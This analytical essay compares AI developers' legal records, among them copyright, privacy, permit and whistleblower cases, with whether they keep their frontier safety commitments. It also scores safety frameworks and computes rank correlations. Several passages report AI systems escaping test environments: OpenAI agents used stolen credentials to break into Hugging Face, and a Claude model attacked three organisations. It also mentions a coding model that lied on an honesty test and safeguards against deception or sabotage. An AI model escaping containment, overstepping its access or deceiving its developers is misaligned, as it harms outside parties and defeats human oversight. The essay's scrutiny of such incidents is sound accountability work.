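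The first order removed most of the doubt about the rule, because Facebook had agreed to its wording. The case is more relevant than its subject suggests, because the company's founder was in charge throughout and now also directs its work on AI. However, the FTC never had to prove its claims at trial.

In 2022, Google gave France's competition authority binding commitments on how it would negotiate with news publishers over the use of their articles. In March 2024, the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking several of those commitments. It found, among other things, that Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, without telling the publishers or the authority. Google agreed not to contest the facts.

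The French authority penalised Google for breaking its promise to be transparent. It left open whether Google needed the publishers' permission to use the articles in this way. A broken promise is better evidence about a safety commitment than a company's position on an unsettled law, which may turn out to be right. But the public record doesn't show who at Google decided not to tell the publishers, or whether those people had the commitments in mind.

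### Gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI began running gas turbines without air-pollution permits to power Colossus, its new data centre in Memphis. The following January it applied to the county for a permit covering 15 turbines. By that spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted 35 in aerial photographs.

xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year, and the county health department had taken much the same view. The department approved the 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. In January 2026 the EPA rejected the idea that temporary turbines of this kind are exempt, in a new national rule. The rule is not a finding that xAI broke the law, and the county's earlier position suggests that the law was at least arguable in 2024.

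The case is still relevant because xAI used the turbines to start training models without waiting for a grid connection or a full permit. A developer faces the same temptation when a safety test would delay a release. xAI later installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the civil-rights group NAACP alleges that it again lacked the permits it needed. If xAI ran turbines there without permits after the EPA's decision, unclear law would be a much weaker excuse.

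### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such a provision and carried his signature. He may have signed without reading closely, as executives often do, or he may have known about the provision. Either would be a concern, because he has final responsibility for the company's safety promises.

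OpenAI removed the provision and released most former staff from the ban on criticism within days, but only after journalists exposed the practice. That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators, and asked the SEC to investigate.

### Why the treatment of critics matters for safety

Most labour disputes have little to do with whether a developer keeps its safety promises. A company that underpays its cleaners may still test its models properly. The exit agreements are more relevant because outsiders rely largely on employees to learn whether a developer follows its frontier safety framework.

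In an invented example, ten employees know that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, and each has an independent 10% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. If fear of losing their jobs or shares cuts each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to 18%.

A clean record is also less reassuring when employees are afraid to speak. Suppose that 20% of developers skip such a test. If employees speak fairly freely, a developer with no known breach has an 8% chance of having skipped it. If they are afraid, the chance is 17%, only slightly below the 20% an observer would have assumed before seeing the record. The construction firms with a poor safety climate had similarly misleading records, because they left most of their injuries out of their logs.

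### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the news came out on 1 October. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI had suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

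The three deny this. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

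In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said that his job was to talk to METR, and that he was told he was losing it because of how he had communicated with them. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor its AI. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material.

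A letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October gave more details. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. This could be a sign that they had something to hide from their employer, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. Such messages also make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers shared.

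The dismissals are ambiguous evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, because protecting model designs is part of safety. A thief with the designs could build a similar system without the safeguards, and frontier safety frameworks usually include promises about security. If the researchers leaked designs, OpenAI was enforcing one of its commitments, but if they discussed safety problems with people whose job was to investigate such problems, it punished the openness needed to check its other commitments. It is not clear from the public evidence which is true, or who made the decision.

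Even if OpenAI was right, remaining employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid any contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI could make this less likely by explaining which kinds of contact it allows.

Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also allege in their letter that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin adds that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers, on 31 August, did not mention these warnings. If this account is accurate, it is direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew of a safety problem and put the schedule first, rather than an inference from the company's record in another field of law.

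### Unsettled law and knowing breaches

The table compares the answers for cases whose main facts are reasonably clear. It leaves out the dismissals because too much about them is in dispute.

| Case | Was the rule clear? | Was the breach knowing? | Was it hidden? | Do the same people decide on safety? | Was it put right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pirated books | Mostly | Yes, on the court's account | Partly | Yes | Partly before the lawsuit |
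| Meta: pirated books | Mostly, but it won on training | It knew the source was pirated | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: Italian privacy fine (annulled) | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Some changes in 2023 |
| X and xAI: posts used to train Grok | Partly | Unclear | Few users knew at first | Yes | Yes, after court action |
| Meta: 2012 privacy order | Yes | Alleged | Alleged | Yes | After the penalty, but the FTC disputes this |
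| Google: promises to French authority | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | After the investigation |
| xAI: Memphis turbines | Disputed | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Permit for 15 turbines |
| OpenAI: exit agreements | Partly | Altman denies knowing | Yes | Yes | Yes, after press reports |

The disputes over training on books and personal data are weak evidence of whether a company will keep its safety commitments, because judges and regulators disagreed about the law and a careful company could have taken the same position. The dispute over the Memphis turbines is more like these than like the knowing breaches, at least for the period before the EPA's rule.

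The pirated books deserve more weight, because people at both companies knew that the copies were illegal and went ahead. The promises that Meta and Google made to regulators also deserve more weight, because each company had accepted the terms itself. The exit agreements may matter most, even though no regulator has penalised OpenAI for them, because they could have kept the public from learning of safety failures.

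These cases do not reliably rank the five companies. Each company has at least one case that looks bad, and the differences between them partly reflect what became public. Anthropic's internal messages are available because authors sued it and a judge quoted them. Nobody outside Google has seen the equivalent discussion about the French publishers. The older companies have also had more time to accumulate cases.

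### A lawsuit over support for slowing down

Acting on a safety concern can add to a company's legal record. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

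The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all expressed support the same day. The lawsuit also cites a July statement in which senior employees at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

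US law clearly forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers, but it is much less clear that four executives make such an agreement when they publicly support the same idea. Amodei saw the risk and wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning. A court could later treat these remarks as evidence that both men knew the law might be a problem, although neither remark is an admission.

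The antitrust suit looks relevant to safety on several of the six questions, because chief executives made the decisions, knew of a possible legal problem, and are also in charge of safety. But the alleged breach is supporting more caution, so if anything the suit should slightly raise confidence that these companies would accept a delay for the sake of safety. In a simple count of lawsuits, it would count against all four defendants and make Meta, which the plaintiffs did not sue, look better by comparison.

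The increase in confidence should be small, because a company gives up little by publicly supporting a slowdown until someone slows down. Companies can also use safety as an excuse to compete less, and a judge may yet find some merit in the plaintiffs' claims. In Huamani's account, the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. A developer can therefore test its own models and delay its own releases without doing what the plaintiffs object to. A promise to pause only if competitors agree to pause too carries more legal risk.

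## AI developers' safety promises set beside their legal record

To test whether an AI developer's legal record predicts how it treats its safety commitments, we also need to know which commitments it has kept, and there is little evidence of that. Outsiders have mostly measured how strong a company's promises are and how much it discloses about its practices. The strength of a promise doesn't show whether the developer kept it, and a developer that works carefully but publishes nothing can score badly on disclosure.

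### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published by 31 December 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was about 53%.

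The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the early signatories' existing practices better. If so, the gap is weak evidence of who tried harder to keep their word, because some of the later signatories hardly develop models of their own.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. These companies may still have had good security and kept the details private, since publishing them could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them.

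Some scores were too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them earned those points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that two researchers working independently agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures what it had disclosed by the end of 2024, and we can't read it as the chance that OpenAI keeps a promise.

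California has since sued OpenAI, the company with the highest score. The state's November 2026 lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI may win, but the lawsuit concerns its internal testing, which a score based on its own publications could hardly have captured. California and the EU have also made some safety practices compulsory, though the White House accord of September 2026 still relies on self-regulation, as Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

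### How strong the promises are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so a low score is not a sign of bad faith.

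Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. This wording makes a framework weaker and harder to break, because a developer that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one. If we counted broken promises, the companies with the vaguest frameworks would probably look the most reliable.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contained, and they acknowledge that a company may not do what its framework promises. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. Their score for Anthropic is also out of date, because it applies to a version of its policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

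The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers practices as well as promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The indicators include the tests a company has run on its models, its treatment of whistleblowers and its models' results on safety benchmarks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute had to assume that what companies told it was true.

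| Developer | White House commitments, disclosed by end of 2024 | Strength of framework | Safety index, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

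The three scores rank the companies in a similar order, but they are not independent. Publishing a lot raises a company's score on all three, and the index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI.

### The promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name 12 companies that had published one and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in the summer of 2026.

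That gives a base rate of one in three for breaking a promise that requires little more than writing a document. This is far above the 5% in the invented example at the start, though 18 companies are too few for a precise estimate. A promise to delay a profitable model would be much harder to keep.

Failure to publish a safety framework was less common among the companies whose legal records we know most about. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all published one, although xAI finished six months late. That delay is therefore almost the only lapse on this commitment that their legal records could have predicted.

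### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI might have broken the law as well as its own commitment.

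OpenAI denied this. In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, its safety report on the model, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that it had no evidence this one could. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

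The defence is weak in several places. OpenAI admitted in the same report that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company had listed long-range autonomy among the abilities it was still learning to evaluate. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards therefore depended on a condition that nobody could reliably check. At least one outsider had also read the framework differently long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered such safeguards.

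To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, in a document it knew critics would read. It had also been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. But it reviewed that activity only afterwards, and it acknowledged that such monitoring would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

OpenAI probably did not meet its framework's requirements as most readers would have understood them. The timing is the most troubling part, because a company that discovers an ambiguity just when a promise becomes inconvenient may be honest, but a company looking for a way out would say the same thing. No independent body could settle the question before the release. California's attorney general would not say at the time whether he was investigating.

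In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, neither of them GPT-5.3-Codex, carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. They had reportedly worked independently for days, so a lack of long-range autonomy could no longer excuse missing safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several safety experts thought these models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. At that level OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company did not say whether it agreed with the experts, and even the founder of the Midas Project accepted that the definition left room for dispute.

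According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August while it tightened its safeguards and rewrote its safety framework. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Pausing one run is a smaller step than halting development, but it is a real sacrifice, and a company that cared nothing for its framework would have had less reason to make it.

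The Midas Project also made the allegation, mentioned earlier, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments. Forlini reports that the allegation concerned the Astra models, which OpenAI had released by September, and that one of the assessments was to cover the danger of losing control of a model.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. The company dropped that promise in version 3, in February 2026, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of such policies.

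Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them would have forced the company to slow down at great cost while its rivals carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

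Karnofsky has a point, because a promise that is ruinous to keep gives the people running the tests a reason not to find problems. But competition was foreseeable. Gallagher cites two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. If Anthropic could foresee this too, it should have promised less.

Whether rewriting a promise amounts to breaking it depends partly on when the company does it. If no model had yet triggered the pause, Anthropic broke no rule in force, and it made the change openly. A company that rewrote the rule after a model failed its tests would effectively be breaking its promise. After Texas City, BP could not change the terms of its promise alone, because it had made that promise in an agreement with OSHA.

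The distinction matters less to someone who relied on the promise. A legislator who saw no need for a law because Anthropic had promised to pause is now in the same position as if Anthropic had broken its word, and so is anyone trying to forecast whether the company would pause.

Any record of promise-keeping should count withdrawn promises separately. Suppose a developer makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and withdraws three. Its success rate is 86% (six out of seven) if the withdrawn promises are left out and 60% if they are included. A company that always withdrew a promise before it became hard to keep would score 100% on the first measure.

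Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect, to comply with the law. Gallagher describes it as much less detailed than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. So Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without obviously breaching SB 53, because its more detailed promises were in the voluntary policy.

Anthropic's main competitors have also retreated from promises to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned theirs, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These companies have quite different legal records, so competition explains their shared retreat better than character does.

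### Late reports at Google and xAI

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings a "material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. Google later said that its additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that people had therefore used the model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

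If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and merely told the public late, which is a much smaller failing than not testing. But outsiders have only Google's word that it ran the tests, and Google did not mention them in its first answer.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues give this as an example of a company not following through. xAI could reply that its framework was still a draft at the time. The draft also contained specific limits on dangerous abilities, which xAI removed from the final version that August. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity.

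The final version still had one precise limit, which was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. As Gallagher describes the rule, it contained no such exception, so this looks like the clearest broken promise of all these cases, partly because xAI had committed to a number. If a competitor that had promised only to "take honesty into account" had released the same model, no one could have shown a breach.

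### The European inquiries

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of enforcement.

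Bloomberg's sources say the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said it had only sent requests for information so far and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

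These investigations may never open, and if they do, they may not lead to a finding. But they would concern whether developers can contain their own models, so a finding would be much more relevant to a safety commitment than a copyright judgment is.

The two companies under scrutiny also have the strongest frameworks and the best grades in the table. Good documents may do little to keep a model contained, or other developers may have had similar incidents and not noticed or reported them. Either way, a developer that said nothing would have faced no questions from the Commission, so detection bias is a problem here too.

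### Do worse legal records go with worse safety scores?

The obvious test is to rank the companies by their legal records, rank them again by their safety scores, and see whether the two lists agree. A rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For six companies with no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank ÷ 35)

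Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders, so some agreement will often arise by chance. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation must reach about 0.89, which means the two lists can differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbouring companies. Only 12 of the 720 orders come that close, and another 12 come equally close to the exact reverse. With the five companies whose legal records the previous section described, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant.

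Even a strong relationship could easily fail such a test. With 16 companies, the number that signed the White House commitments, a correlation of about 0.5 would be enough to pass. But including all 16 would require comparable legal records for companies as different as Apple and Stability AI, and differences between their businesses could explain the result.

The legal ranking also depends largely on judgement. If we rank the five companies by the largest payment in the cases described earlier, OpenAI and xAI tie for the cleanest record, since a court annulled OpenAI's Italian fine. Google comes next with €250 million, then Anthropic with $1.5 billion and Meta with $5 billion. The correlation between a clean record and a good grade in the safety index is then about −0.15, or almost nothing. If we move only xAI, ranking it worst because it ran gas turbines without permits, the correlation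 rises to 0.7. Neither correlation is statistically significant.

Size, age and openness distort both lists. Google and Meta have had longer than Anthropic to face lawsuits, and they have more staff to write safety reports. The companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement were also large. Openness usually raises a company's safety score, but it can also lengthen its legal record, because regulators and plaintiffs can use what the company discloses.

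The safety index includes user privacy and the treatment of whistleblowers, so it counts some of the same conduct as the legal record. Part of any correlation between the two would come from that overlap. An outsider can't remove the overlap cleanly, because the experts gave one grade for each broad area and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered.

The available data therefore can't show that developers with worse legal records keep fewer safety promises, and they can't show the opposite either.

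### Evidence closer to the promise

A developer's record on earlier safety promises is better evidence of whether it will keep new ones than its copyright or privacy cases, because it concerns the same kind of commitment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 gave observers a specific reason to doubt OpenAI's safeguards during internal use, five months before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's copyright record gave them no such reason. As with BP, though, the earlier warning stands out partly because something went wrong later.

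Outside testing is valuable because the tester can contradict the company. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a US government institute direct access to their models, according to Wang and colleagues. But testing what a model can do doesn't show whether the developer can contain it. OpenAI led the safety index's section on risk assessment, partly for its work with external testers. The index's evidence closed in early June 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in July.

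Few companies promise independent checks on their own decisions. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined did not mention internal audits. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's internal safety advisers. Outsiders trying to judge whether executives are reliable must currently trust those executives.

Whistleblower protection matters because a lack of complaints is less reassuring when staff are afraid to speak, as with OpenAI's exit agreements. A written policy is not enough. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but Meta has undermined it by enforcing an agreement that bars a person from criticising the company.

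Legal duties make a promise harder to ignore. SB 53 forbids large developers to make misleading statements about their compliance, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. That is trivial for OpenAI, which Gallagher says is worth $730 billion. It is also unclear what would count as a violation, and developers can choose how much to promise. The EU's fines of up to 3% of annual sales would be a much larger penalty. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to influence a law that was likely to get stricter anyway.

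Enforcement can also produce evidence that no scorecard has. In September 2026 California subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the break-in and other incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state later sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. A court may decide whether OpenAI did what it said it was doing. If such cases become common, developers will have a record of violations on safety itself, as plants do on clean air. Plants' past clean-air violations did help to predict later ones.

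### Promises with dates

Until then, the most useful promises are those with a date or a number that someone can check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made several on 30 November 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table also includes the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

| Promise | What would count as breaking it? | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
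| Anthropic: delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 | Starting before January | Only if the company, its staff or an auditor told them |
| Anthropic: wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities | Using it sooner | Only with inside information |
| Anthropic: hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Unclear, because "improve" has no stated measure | They would see the release but could not easily judge the filters |
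| Six White House signatories: hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 | Having no auditor by that date | Yes, if the companies name their auditors |

Anthropic's two most precise promises are the hardest for outsiders to check, though an auditor with access to its training logs could check both in an afternoon. Its promise about releases is easy to monitor but sets no clear standard.

A company should gain only a little credit for keeping one of these promises, because they are fairly easy to keep. Suppose 95% of reliable developers would keep a promise to wait six weeks, and 80% of unreliable ones would too. Keeping it would then multiply the odds that a developer is reliable by only about 1.2 (95 ÷ 80). Breaking it would divide those odds by four, because unreliable developers are four times as likely to break it (20% against 5%).
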